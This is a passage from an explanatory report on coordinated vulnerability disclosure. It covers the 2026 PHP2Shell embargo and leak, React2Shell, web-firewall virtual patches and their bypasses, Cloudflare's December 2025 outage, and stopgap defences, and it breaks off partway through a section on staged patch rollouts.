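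Organisations that find vulnerabilities can also protect themselves before the public gets a fix. Under OpenAI's policy, a member of its disclosure team checks whether OpenAI uses the affected software and, if so, alerts the relevant staff. This is sensible, but it means that an AI company that finds thousands of flaws will regularly be among the best-protected users of other people's software, whatever the criteria for giving outsiders early access to fixes.

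On Hacker News, tptacek objected to giving some organisations the fix first, preferring that people know about a flaw to having it concealed "while designated elites perform a process". tptacek gave the example of Zenbleed, a processor flaw that the researcher Tavis Ormandy made public in 2023. tptacek's team had to scramble to respond and still thought Ormandy had made a principled decision. Immediate disclosure treats everyone equally in that they all get the same information at the same time, but it does not protect them equally, because a school with one part-time administrator will take longer to respond than a team that can act the same day.

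Excluded organisations have sometimes won better access. Partners in Project Glasswing at first had to keep their findings within the programme, under confidentiality terms they had requested. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic revised the terms in May 2026 so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme left out most financial supervisors. Partners do not have to share their findings, so outsiders still depend on their goodwill.

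Maintainers can narrow the gap between organisations that get a fix early and those that don't, without telling everyone about the vulnerability in advance. They can publish their criteria for early notice beforehand and the list of recipients afterwards, so that a small hosting company can see why a rival heard first and apply for early notice next time. A trusted body for hospitals or schools could also prepare instructions during the embargo and send them to its members as soon as the fix is public.

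Maintainers can also announce the date of a release and the severity of the flaw it fixes, without describing the flaw. The maintainers of the encryption library OpenSSL did this in October 2022, giving a week's notice of an important security release, so even an administrator with no special connections could keep the day free. Attackers also learn from such a notice which program to search, and with current AI models they may be able to find the flaw within a week. A day's notice would be safer and would still let a small organisation have someone at work when the patch arrives.

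OpenAI has raised a more drastic possibility for systems whose owners never respond, which is to scan the whole internet continuously and either alert the owner of a vulnerable system or patch it directly. It has also asked whether governments and operators should be allowed to use a flaw to get back into and repair systems they own or manage but can no longer administer. Such a repair may be the only way a forgotten server gets patched, but on a hospital's network, an uninvited repair could break a machine that someone is using, and the person responsible might not know who had changed it.

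## The PHP flaws of October 2026

In autumn 2026, close to 100 vendors prepared in secret for fixes to two flaws in PHP. The secret came out about a day before the patches, but the mass attacks many people feared did not follow.

Web servers use PHP to build pages as visitors request them. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use it, including those built with WordPress. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, were in parts of PHP that nearly every request uses. When a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, the first flaw could leave unfinished data that PHP later treated as valid. The second could leave PHP using memory that had belonged to an earlier visitor's request. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on the server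 without logging in.

On one common type of server, an attacker could exploit the first flaw under PHP's default settings before the website's code ran, so a site could be vulnerable even if its own code had no errors.

Counts of affected machines vary widely. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites an analysis that found PHP on 5.1 million internet addresses, at least 758,000 of them running versions that PHP's developers no longer supported. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) puts the number of potentially affected systems at more than 22.6 million. One address can serve many websites, and neither figure shows how many systems an attacker could have taken over. But either number is too large for PHP's developers to have warned every owner privately.

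### A weakness without a known attack

PHP's developers had seen parts of the problem years earlier. *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that later reported the flaws, describes a 2020 bug report from a user who had noticed that PHP did not clean up properly after running out of memory. The report got little attention.

In 2024, the security firm Quarkslab audited PHP's code. While fixing a problem the audit found, a PHP developer saw the first signs of the more serious memory flaw. The developers could imagine how an attacker might exploit it but found no working method, and they gave priority to problems with clearer consequences.

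The security team still considered several repairs. One would have broken existing programs, another would have given attackers a new way to overload a server, and a third needed changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus and could not reach it, so work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays several of the developers, calls this delay "a structural failure" and says the team is moving to majority decisions.

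Calif's simpler explanation is that nobody had proved the flaw exploitable. This fits with the other explanation, because without a working exploit the team was weighing certain damage to existing programs against an attack that might not be possible. The team also faced no publication deadline from an outside finder, since the developer who noticed the flaw worked for the project.

In 2026, AI mainly helped researchers show that an attack was possible. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif began its own audit on 30 July as part of Patch the Planet, and did not expect to find anything critical in code that so many others had searched with AI. Within days, its researchers found the first piece of the attack after asking questions based on a PHP memory flaw that their colleague Stefan Esser had discovered in 2004. Calif reported a working attack on 11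 August, and the repair became the Foundation's top priority.

OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day. The Foundation calls this report independent, but Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, so the coincidence is less surprising. Wiz reported further ways to attack the flaw on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. Three organisations had found the problem within two weeks, so the developers had good reason to doubt it would stay secret for long.

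### Ten weeks of preparation

The release came 71 days after Calif's report. Developers spent part of that time on the code, because the same mistake could appear in many places. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, a security engineer at the Foundation, explains that missing one instance would have meant another release. He credits three developers who worked on the code day and night. The Foundation employed them full time, so they could drop everything else, which volunteers with other jobs could not have done.

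The developers also had to get the fix to distributors, because they publish PHP as source code and most servers run a version that someone else has built from it. Linux distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat had to prepare packages, and makers of Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, had to prepare updated images. Distributors received the patch early so that users could update as soon as the flaws became public. The developers also helped adapt the fix for versions they no longer support. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists such fixes for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, but the flaws go back to version 5.4, so owners of the oldest systems had to upgrade or find another defence.

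OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts that PHP's team could not reach directly. Firewall vendors, including Cloudflare, worked with the team to have filters ready before release day. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member, puts the number of participating vendors at close to 100. The vendors had different amounts of time to prepare. Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software images, received the full details on 17 October, five days before the planned release.

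It is harder to tell which hosting companies had installed the patch in advance. *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) announced on release day that WordPress.com sites were already protected. But it appeared about six hours after the patches, and a large host can update its servers in that time without early notice. The hosting company DreamHost also reported that it had updated its whole network, without showing that it had started early.

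Release day was confusing for those outside the circle. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who first had to find out whether their systems used PHP, then look for a fixed version and check that it had installed properly. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

### How the secret came out

The Foundation had planned the release for Thursday 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, the two CVE numbers began circulating on forums and social media, with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. No technical details leaked at that point, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The Foundation brought the release forward to Wednesday. It decided against publishing immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy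 way to update.

Five hours after the first leak, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. The firm deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation believes they helped people trying to build exploits.

Before the patches came out, outsiders were guessing at defences, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of their advice. One suggestion was to switch off the feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. Gina Peter Banyard, a PHP developer, replied that only patching would do, adding "I sadly know too much." The official advisory later listed the same feature among those to switch off as a temporary measure. Outsiders had thus identified one of the right places to look before the release. This fits Madhavapeddy's warning about rumours, although developing an exploit would still take much more than knowing which feature to suspect.

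The table lists the main events in order. The attack sightings come from OffSeq and an Amazon statement that Tsai quotes. Both companies run honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy receives the earliest reported attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers begin circulating |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes its video by mistake |
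| 20 October, 21:57 | An OffSeq decoy receives its first exploit-like request |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Amazon's decoys receive further attempts |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed images |
| 21 October, 14:00 | The embargo ends and PHP's developers release the patches |

Published accounts seem to disagree about some of these times. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) places the leak one day before the scheduled release, which fits the new date, while the Foundation places it two days before, which fits the original date. The 10:00 a.m. release time in some American accounts is the same as 14:00 UTC. The start of the leak is less certain. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, says news began to get out on Monday, a day before the CVE numbers appeared, but he may be referring to vaguer rumours.

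Waiting 23 hours after the CVE numbers leaked seems reasonable, because attackers could learn little from the numbers alone and most users depended on packages that were not ready. The case for silence was weaker once the video was out. The Foundation could have published its temporary measures that evening, but this would have confirmed to attackers which features to examine.

### Chainguard's early release

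Chainguard published its fixed images more than six hours before the coordinated release. According to Barnes, Lorenc justified this partly by how easily the company had found the flaw itself. One of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard gave a leading AI model a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP and found the same flaw, as attackers presumably could.

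Lorenc also pointed to how much was already public. He says several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed exploits in the wild by Tuesday night. He argues that coordinated disclosure guidelines allow early release in that situation. Chainguard let anyone use the fixed images, not only its customers.

Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that the vendors had reported only people "probing, trying to exploit", and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both statements could be true if Lorenc told other vendors but not PHP's developers. Neither man has said exactly whom Chainguard told, or when.

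The Foundation mainly objects that an attacker could study the fix in Chainguard's images while other PHP users were still waiting for theirs. Barnes, who runs a PHP news site, sides with the Foundation and adds that someone is always probing, so no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the patches came out, so Lorenc had reason to think attackers were at work. But Amazon could not say whether the attempts it recorded would have succeeded on a real system, which supports Adermann's distinction.

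Chainguard's quick rediscovery is less telling because the company knew to search PHP and knew there was something serious to find. Calif's researchers had no such tip and needed ideas from earlier PHP research to find a flaw in code that others had already searched with AI. By Tuesday afternoon, however, everyone else had much the same hint from the leaked CVE numbers, so Lorenc's argument was stronger on the night he decided than it would have been a few days earlier.

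Invented numbers can illustrate how sure Chainguard needed to be that attackers already had a working exploit. Suppose its images protected 1% of PHP servers during those six hours, and there was a 10% chance that an attacker would study them and build a working exploit almost at once. If attackers already had an exploit, early release protected the 1%. If they did not, it put the other 99% at a 10% risk. Early release would then reduce the expected exposure only if the chance that attackers already had an exploit was above about 91%. If all distributors had released together and protected half of the servers, the threshold would have been about 9%.

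The difference arises because one distributor can protect only its own users, while everyone else bears the risk. This is a good reason to leave the decision to the group, if the group can decide quickly. Adermann says the participants reviewed the embargo repeatedly as new information arrived. They might still have avoided the dispute by agreeing beforehand whether a failed attempt counts as exploitation, and who may act on it. Lorenc says Chainguard now works through hundreds of disclosures a day, so distributors will probably face such decisions often.

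The six hours probably made little difference. A day after the release, nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation.

### Attempts, successful attacks and breaches

Many early reports of PHP2Shell attacks counted attempts, which are requests that look like the attack but may well fail. In a successful exploitation, the attacker's code runs, but the server may be a researcher's decoy. In a breach, an attacker gets into a real organisation's system.

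*PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) gives early figures from Cloudflare and from the maker of Wordfence, a firewall for WordPress sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* covers honeypots run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab and by Adel Karimi, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) adds a figure from GreyNoise. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes the most serious case.

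| Source | Where it looked | What it recorded | Type of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeq | Decoys that attackers cannot actually exploit | 9 source addresses, 20 to 22 October | Attempts |
| Cloudflare | Traffic crossing its network | Millions of requests by late 21 October | Attempts |
| Wordfence | More than 5 million WordPress sites | More than 74,000 blocked requests by 22 October, no confirmed compromise | Attempts |
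| Delft | Decoys and monitoring of unused addresses | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October | Attempts |
| Karimi | Decoys running vulnerable PHP | 35 cases in which attackers gained a command line | Successful exploitation |
| GreyNoise | Its monitoring of internet attacks | At least 6 successes by 29 October | Successful exploitation |
| Dream | Files recovered from an attack operation | 25 compromised servers | Breaches |

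These counts cannot be added together, because one attacker can send thousands of requests from many addresses and some of the traffic may have come from researchers testing for the flaw. Cloudflare's figures are more useful for showing when the attempts came. Cloudflare recorded thousands in the ten hours before the announcement and tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, so the rate rose at least thirteenfold. Riley similarly reports that new exploits came out within hours of the patches and that attackers tried them on Amazon's decoys almost at once. The embargo had evidently not kept every attacker away, but most of the attempts came after the announcement.

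Amazon's sighting on 17 October is the most worrying of the early ones, because it came three days before the CVE numbers and Calif's video appeared. The request came through a commercial anonymising service, so Amazon suspected a hostile actor, but it does not know how the sender learned of the flaw. Someone in the disclosure group could have leaked it, or the sender could have found it independently, as Chainguard had the night before with the help of a vague tip.

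Attackers remained active after the first day. Delft's busiest hour came on the morning of 26 October, with more than 5,100 requests. By then, 171 of its source addresses had moved from probing to sending code to run on the target. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs thought this probably meant someone had an exploit they believed would work.

Karimi's records confirmed that such attacks could work, because they link each captured request to a command line that the attacker gained on the decoy. But he had configured the server to make exploitation easier, so we cannot use the 35 cases to estimate how often the same attack would work on an ordinary website.

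On 23 October, Palo Alto Networks' research unit linked an intrusion at a European government agency to PHP2Shell. Two days later, it withdrew the statement because it could not confirm that the attackers had used PHP2Shell to get in.

Dream's evidence is stronger. On 25 October, its researchers found attack logs, lists of targets and an exploit tailored to particular versions of a firewall product. The attackers had used PHP2Shell to run commands on the firewalls and a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control of them. They compromised 25 machines in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, then concentrated on three in an environment affiliated with the US government, where they extracted login credentials.

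Dream did not name the firewall's maker, but Arghire identifies the devices as Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers*, adds that they seem to have been running outdated software. Dream suspects a Chinese group that used AI tools, since the attackers had installed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and an AI attack platform. Those tools could have helped build the exploit, but their presence alone does not show how much they contributed.

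### Why mass attacks did not follow

Five days after the release, the security company Sophos said that PHP2Shell had not become the mass exploitation event the industry had expected. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr gave "a firm 'No'" to the question of whether attackers had a reliable way to exploit servers indiscriminately. By 30 October, Arghire still knew of no compromised WordPress site.

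Advance preparation protected many sites, but it was probably not the main obstacle to attackers. Distributors had packages ready, and some hosts could update thousands of sites at once. Filters also protected websites behind Cloudflare or Wordfence, including those whose owners had not patched. However, OffSeq estimates that millions of servers remained vulnerable, and many servers are not behind such a filter. If preparation had been the main obstacle, attackers should have taken over large numbers of the servers that had neither defence.

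Taking websites offline can explain even less, because it affected only hundreds of sites out of millions. It may still have been worthwhile for a government agency with sensitive data. Publicity pushed administrators to patch, and the US government gave federal agencies until 29 October to do so, but attack traffic also rose sharply as soon as the flaws became public.

The best-supported explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit on ordinary servers. According to the computer scientist Steve Bagley, cited by Tsai, an attacker's requests have to reach the same slot on the server. This is easy to arrange on a test machine with no other visitors, but on a busy website other people's requests keep getting in the way. Karimi's favourable set-up avoided this difficulty. Wiz, which had found ways to attack the flaw, knew of no public exploit that worked against an arbitrary target. Dusch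 checked several exploits that people were showing off on social media and found that they worked only against a specially modified Docker container.

But a skilled team could overcome these obstacles. Dan Guido, the head of Trail of Bits, described his company's unreleased exploit as "production-grade". He said it worked under load on normally configured servers of both common types, then took full control of the machine. Partners also told Wiz privately that their exploits worked against a variety of targets. Websites were therefore safer in October partly because the people known to have the best exploits chose not to publish them. Someone less careful could build one later, and John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expected new ways of exploiting the flaws to appear for many months.

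This makes PHP2Shell a poor measure of how much harm staged disclosure prevents. Servers with early protection mostly escaped compromise, but servers without it seem to have mostly escaped too. Wordfence's record of no confirmed compromises across 5 million sites could mean that the filter worked well or that the exploits worked poorly. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing compromises on similar servers with and without early patches or filters. If a reliable exploit had been public on 21 October, the same ten weeks of preparation could have prevented a great deal of harm.

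### A further flaw, made public before its patch

On 23 October, PHP's developers published an advisory about another flaw that could let attackers run code, apparently CVE-2026-115560. This time they had no patch, and they advised users to switch off upload-progress tracking and wait for the next regular bugfix release. Administrators who had already switched it off on Wednesday did not need to do anything more.

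Descriptions of the danger varied. In *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, Fadilpašić (2026) pointed out that there was no emergency patch, while Dusch called the flaw minor compared with the first two because it needed very particular conditions. OffSeq also noted that it affects only unusual configurations.

Open disclosure had clear advantages here. Everyone learned of the danger and the defence at the same time, and no distributor had to keep a secret while its users were exposed. Disclosure also gave attackers until the regular release to study the flaw, but administrators could protect a server by changing one setting, which was faster than installing a new version of PHP.

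The first two flaws had no equally simple workaround. Switching off upload tracking closed only one of several routes, so publishing them before the patch would have left many servers only partly protected against a much more serious attack. CVE-2026-115560 therefore supports publishing early when a flaw is narrow and has a simple, complete workaround, but it does not show what would have happened if the developers had handled PHP2Shell in the open. Many administrators had also changed the setting two days earlier, so part of the protection came from the first release.

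Researchers continued to find related problems. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) described in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* how an attacker might run code by interrupting PHP while it replaced a visitor's stored session data. The October patches had shown what kind of mistake to look for, so anyone could search for more cases. If the first group finds such flaws before publication, as OpenAI's plan intends, administrators have to update only once.

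## Blocking attacks before the patch is installed

Filters like those used against PHP2Shell, also called virtual patches, can reach millions of sites in under a minute. But they don't fix the software itself, so an attacker who gets around the filter can still exploit the vulnerability.

### How a filter rule works

A web application firewall receives each request before the website does. It checks the requested address, the accompanying technical details and any data the visitor sent, such as a form or an uploaded picture, against a list of rules. It then passes the request on, records it or blocks it. The *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security group, notes that the firewall can be a separate device, a plug-in for the web server or part of the application.

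Cloudflare runs such a firewall on its own network, which carries visitors' traffic to its customers' sites, so one new rule can protect all of those sites. A rule reaches the whole network in under 30 seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026).

Writing the rule takes longer, because an analyst first has to know what an attack looks like. For the image library, the analyst would work out which feature of the reported file triggers the flaw, write a rule that rejects uploads with that feature, and test it on variations of the file and on ordinary pictures. The firewall cannot safely run a suspicious request to see what it does, so the rule has to rely on the request's form. Broadening the rule to catch more variations of the attack could also block legitimate uploads, such as the hospital's largest scans.

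Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview* describes how the company normally catches such mistakes. For the first week, a new rule only logs the requests it matches, and customers can check whether any of them were legitimate. In the second week, the rule starts blocking. In an emergency, Cloudflare can skip the first week.

A rule released under embargo can also reveal information about the flaw. Cloudflare released its rule for the React flaw the day before the flaw became public, under the name "RCE Generic - Framework", where RCE stands for remote code execution. The public notice, *WAF Release* (2025), did not mention React, but it revealed that widely used web frameworks had a critical flaw and what general type of mistake caused it. If Madhavapeddy is right that a rumour is enough for an AI agent, a notice like this is riskier now than it was in 2025.

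### React2Shell

React, which began at Meta, is a toolkit for building web pages. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported that an attacker could take over many of the servers running it by sending each a single request, without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182 or React2Shell, received the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to React (2025), the developers had a fix on 1 December and released it on 3 December.

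Vercel, which maintains Next.js, a popular framework built on React, coordinated much of the response. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Netlify, Fastly and Deno among the companies it contacted before the vulnerability became public. Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, relied partly on his relationships with security leaders at the large providers, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*. "We have to do better as an industry," he told the site. A small host that nobody at Vercel knew could easily have heard nothing until the patch came out.

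Cloudflare had its rule running by 17:00 GMT on 2 December (Cloudflare, 2025). The rule blocked matching requests from the start for both free and paying customers, and Cloudflare recorded no attempted attacks before the announcement. Fastly also released a virtual patch. Vercel used a firewall rule and later added a defence inside the application that stops React from running text as code while it builds a page. Deno had built the first such defence. According to Vercel, every major platform provider had some protection in place on publication day, though React's developers warned users not to depend on it.

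Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within hours, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Some of those early attempts probably failed, because no working exploit was public yet. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirmed a working public exploit on the afternoon of 4 December, American time. *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) puts this within 30 hours of the patch. So anyone who could patch in a day was ahead of attackers who depended on public exploits, but not of those who could write their own.

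The number of compromised systems is unknown. Palo Alto Networks had counted more than 30 compromised organisations by 6 December, according to Particle's news digest *React2Shell Exploited in the Wild*, and more than 60 by the middle of the month, according to CyberScoop. The true total could be many times higher, because these counts include only the cases that one company confirmed, and the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for exposed systems, had found over 77,000 vulnerable addresses. One server could also have several intruders. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's incident-response centre JPCERT/CC, describes many groups using the flaw within days.

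Cloudflare's rules had matched 582 million requests by 11 December. As with PHP2Shell, some of these were probably tests by security teams, and many others would have gone to servers that did not run React.

### Twenty ways past a filter

Miggo, a security company, reported that attackers were getting past the first filters on major vendors' firewalls by adding junk data to their requests. Firewalls often check only the first part of a long request, so enough junk can push the harmful part past the part the firewall checks. Miggo did not say how often this worked.

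To find such gaps before attackers did, Vercel offered $50,000 for each new way around its firewall, and 116 researchers sent in 156 reports. Vercel paid just over $1 million for 20 distinct techniques and updated its rules 20 times in 48 hours. As its engineers got used to the work, the average time from report to updated rule fell from two hours to 30 minutes. They found AI models very useful for reproducing the subtler techniques. Vercel also shared the techniques with other providers.

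The second defence gave Vercel an unusual way to check the first, its firewall. This second defence now covers 96% of the traffic on Vercel's platform and raises an alarm whenever an attack that got past the firewall tries to run code. Vercel concludes from these alarms that the firewall was highly effective. The alarms are better evidence than a count of blocked requests, which leaves out the attacks that the firewall missed. But Vercel sells the firewall and has not published the number of alarms.

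Other providers may struggle to match this result. Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses*, by a team that earned part of the bounty, points out that Vercel's customers run on fairly uniform software, so Vercel can make its firewall interpret requests the same way as the servers behind it. A general provider protects many kinds of server, and attackers can exploit differences in how the firewall and the server interpret the same request.

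### The Cloudflare outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare also tried to inspect more of each long request, and in doing so it took down part of its own network. Its firewall had been holding up to 128 kilobytes of each request in memory for inspection (Cloudflare, 2025). Next.js accepts requests of up to one megabyte by default, so Cloudflare began raising its limit to match.

This change went out gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The tool did not affect customers' traffic and nobody needed it at the time, so they switched it off. They did this through a separate system for changing settings, which sent the instruction to every server within seconds.

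On Cloudflare's older servers, switching off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The software skipped the test rules as intended, but then failed when it looked for their results and found none. From 08:47 UTC, every affected website returned an error page to almost every visitor. Automated alerts reached staff three minutes later, but the network did not fully recover until 09:12.

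The affected sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes, roughly equivalent to losing all traffic for seven minutes. The outage affected only customers who used the older servers and had Cloudflare's managed rules switched on. Those rules included the React filter for paying customers, so some customers' websites went offline because they had the protection.

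Cloudflare had suffered a similar failure on 18 November, when another setting spread instantly and disrupted its network for over two hours. It had started work to prevent a repeat but had not finished. The underlying problem, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), was that changes to settings skipped the safeguards used for new software, although a bad setting could do as much damage as bad code. New software went first to employees and then to growing groups of customers, and Cloudflare could withdraw it automatically if something broke.

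Cloudflare completed the repairs in spring 2026, slightly later than planned. According to Cloudflare, a new system called Snapstone now releases most settings changes in stages, monitors the effects and reverses a change if errors rise. If a server receives settings it cannot use, it should continue with the last ones that worked. If that is impossible, the server either lets traffic through with reduced protection or stops it, depending on what engineers chose in advance for each service.

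That choice is difficult with a firewall. Letting traffic through keeps websites running but exposes the unpatched ones. At the illustrative rate of 0.1% a day, attackers would compromise about 17 of a million unpatched systems left without a filter for 25 minutes. That seems less harmful than taking them all offline, although the number could be far higher at the peak of a mass campaign. A bank might reasonably prefer to block traffic and show visitors an error page.

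Even an emergency filter should go to a small group of servers first, though the stages can be very short. On 5 December, the alerts came within three minutes, so a five-minute pause after the first 1% of servers would probably have confined the failure to a small fraction of the traffic. A five-minute delay matters little when attacks continue for weeks. The change that caused the outage could have waited much longer, since switching off an unused test tool protected nobody, but engineers can easily treat every related task as equally urgent in an emergency.

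Cloudflare may still be releasing firewall rules too quickly to catch problems during rollout. In June 2026, after completing the repairs, it presented the ability to spread new rules to every server in 30 seconds as a strength. That speed leaves almost no time to notice a problem on the first few servers, so any testing has to happen before release.

### Flaws that a filter cannot recognise

A filter at a provider can only block attacks that pass through the provider. An attacker who discovers the server's own internet address can bypass it if the server accepts direct connections. The filter also doesn't stop an intruder already inside the organisation's network.

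Some attacks look too much like normal use for a firewall to block. In May 2026, the developers of React and Next.js disclosed 12 further flaws, and Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) describes what the company's firewall could do about each.

| Protection available from Cloudflare | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Existing rules already blocked the attack | 1 |
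| Cloudflare was still investigating | 2 |
| Customers could write their own rule, but a rule for everyone might break websites | 5 |
| No safe general rule was possible | 4 |

The first row shows the best case for filters, because rules Cloudflare had written for earlier flaws also matched the new attack. But two of the four flaws in the last row were high-severity. One let visitors bypass a site's access checks, and a request that does this may look like an ordinary page request. Cloudflare also said it was still investigating some flaws because it had received very little advance notice. Early notice therefore affects how good the first filter is and how soon it appears.

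Java4Shell, a flaw in the programming language Java, was harder to filter than React2Shell. According to Arntz (2026), researchers found it with AI. Java's maintainers patched it on 17 November 2026. The flaw is in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as plain text. Programs use Base64 in many parts of a request, including login tokens, so a rule that blocks all malformed Base64 could lock out legitimate users. Cloudflare (2026) released six rules for paying customers the day after the patch, but set them to log matching requests instead of blocking them, so the rules gave no protection until customers switched on blocking themselves.

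CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) reports no observed mass exploitation of the flaw by the end of November. As with PHP2Shell, this may be because the flaw is hard to exploit.

AI makes filters easier to defeat because a model can learn which requests the firewall blocks and rewrite the attack until one gets through. Human researchers found 20 ways past Vercel's firewall in a few days, and an attacker with capable agents could run a similar search in private. Generating many versions of an exploit is less dangerous. Cloudflare found that a model can produce thousands, but many share the same recognisable feature, so a single rule stops them.

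Providers are trying to recognise attacks they have no rule for. Cloudflare usually aims to have a working rule within 12 hours of an exploit's publication. It considers this too slow, and now also scores every request by how closely it resembles past attacks. Cloudflare gives no error rates for these scores, so it is hard to judge how many new attacks they would stop. Repeated testing is still necessary. Cloudflare revised its PHP rules three times in a week after researchers reported problems, according to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

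### Other ways to hold off an attack

Administrators who can neither patch nor rely on a filter have several other options. The speeds in the table are rough estimates and assume someone is available to do the work.

| Stopgap | Speed | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at a provider | Seconds to spread, hours to write | Recognisable attacks that pass through the provider | Blocked customers, and gaps that attackers may find |
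| Defence inside the application | Hours to days | Attacks that need the blocked function, however the request looks | Programs that use the function stop working |
| Switching off a feature | Minutes | The whole flaw, if it depends on that feature | Users lose the feature |
| Isolating the service | Minutes to hours | Attackers outside the permitted network | Outside users lose access |
| Going offline | Minutes | Every attack over the internet | The whole service stops |

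Switching off a vulnerable feature is often the best choice when few people use it, and attackers cannot get around it by disguising a request. But defenders must know exactly what the flaw is, and the protection is only partial when attackers have other routes, as with PHP2Shell. The feature affected by Java4Shell is so basic that many applications could not work without it.

Some workarounds require substantial engineering work. A vulnerability in Next.js let attackers bypass access checks, and Cloudflare's *Changelog* advised site owners who could not upgrade to move those checks into the code for each page. On a large site, this could take longer than testing the patch.

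Isolation suits services that only a few people need to reach. *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, an advisory on React2Shell from BGD e-GOV CIRT, the Bangladeshi government's incident-response team, suggested limiting access to internal networks or a list of approved addresses. A hospital can do this with its scanners, which outsiders have no reason to connect to, but an online shop has to accept connections from customers it doesn't know.

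Going offline makes sense when a break-in would do far more harm than a day without the service. It is also the only option in the table that requires no knowledge of the flaw, which helps explain why governments took sites down on the day of the PHP release. A small organisation may also go offline overnight because nobody will be awake to respond to an attack.

### Buying time

A filter is most useful when it gives administrators time to test a patch properly. After trying Anthropic's Mythos Preview, Cloudflare reported that several security teams now aim to install patches within two hours of a flaw's publication. A team whose regression tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them, and an untested patch may cause worse problems than the flaw it fixes. In the earlier example of a million systems, each day's delay led to about 1,000 compromises. A filter that stops 90% of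 attacks would reduce that to about 100.

The same filter can do harm if it makes owners feel safe enough to delay patching. In the example, it reduces the total from about 28,900 compromises to about 2,900. But if owners then patch so slowly that the unpatched share halves every 200 days instead of every 20, the total returns to about 28,900.

Slow patching also leaves more systems exposed if the filter fails. If someone published a reliable way around it on day 30, all the unpatched systems would lose their protection that day. Of the million systems, that would be about 350,000 at the original pace and about 900,000 at the slower pace. Attackers have plenty of time to look for a bypass. CyberScoop reported that weeks after React2Shell became public, GreyNoise was still recording 300,000 to 400,000 attempts a day to exploit it.

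When the filter goes live, an owner can guard against this by setting a date for installing the patch and treating a missed date as a problem, even if the filter has blocked every attack so far. Providers can also help. Vercel, for example, warned customers with vulnerable sites, gave them a tool that made the upgrade, and had an AI agent propose the code changes. The hospital's oldest scanner will never get a patch, so its owner needs a date for replacing it instead.

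## Installing a patch in steps across many machines

If an owner installs a faulty patch on every machine at once, all of them may stop working. In a staged rollout, a small group of machines gets the patch first, and larger groups follow if nothing serious breaks.

Suppose the hosting company runs 60,000 servers that use the image library. A routine rollout might go like this:

1. Engineers patch a few test servers that hold copies of customers' websites and check that the sites still work.
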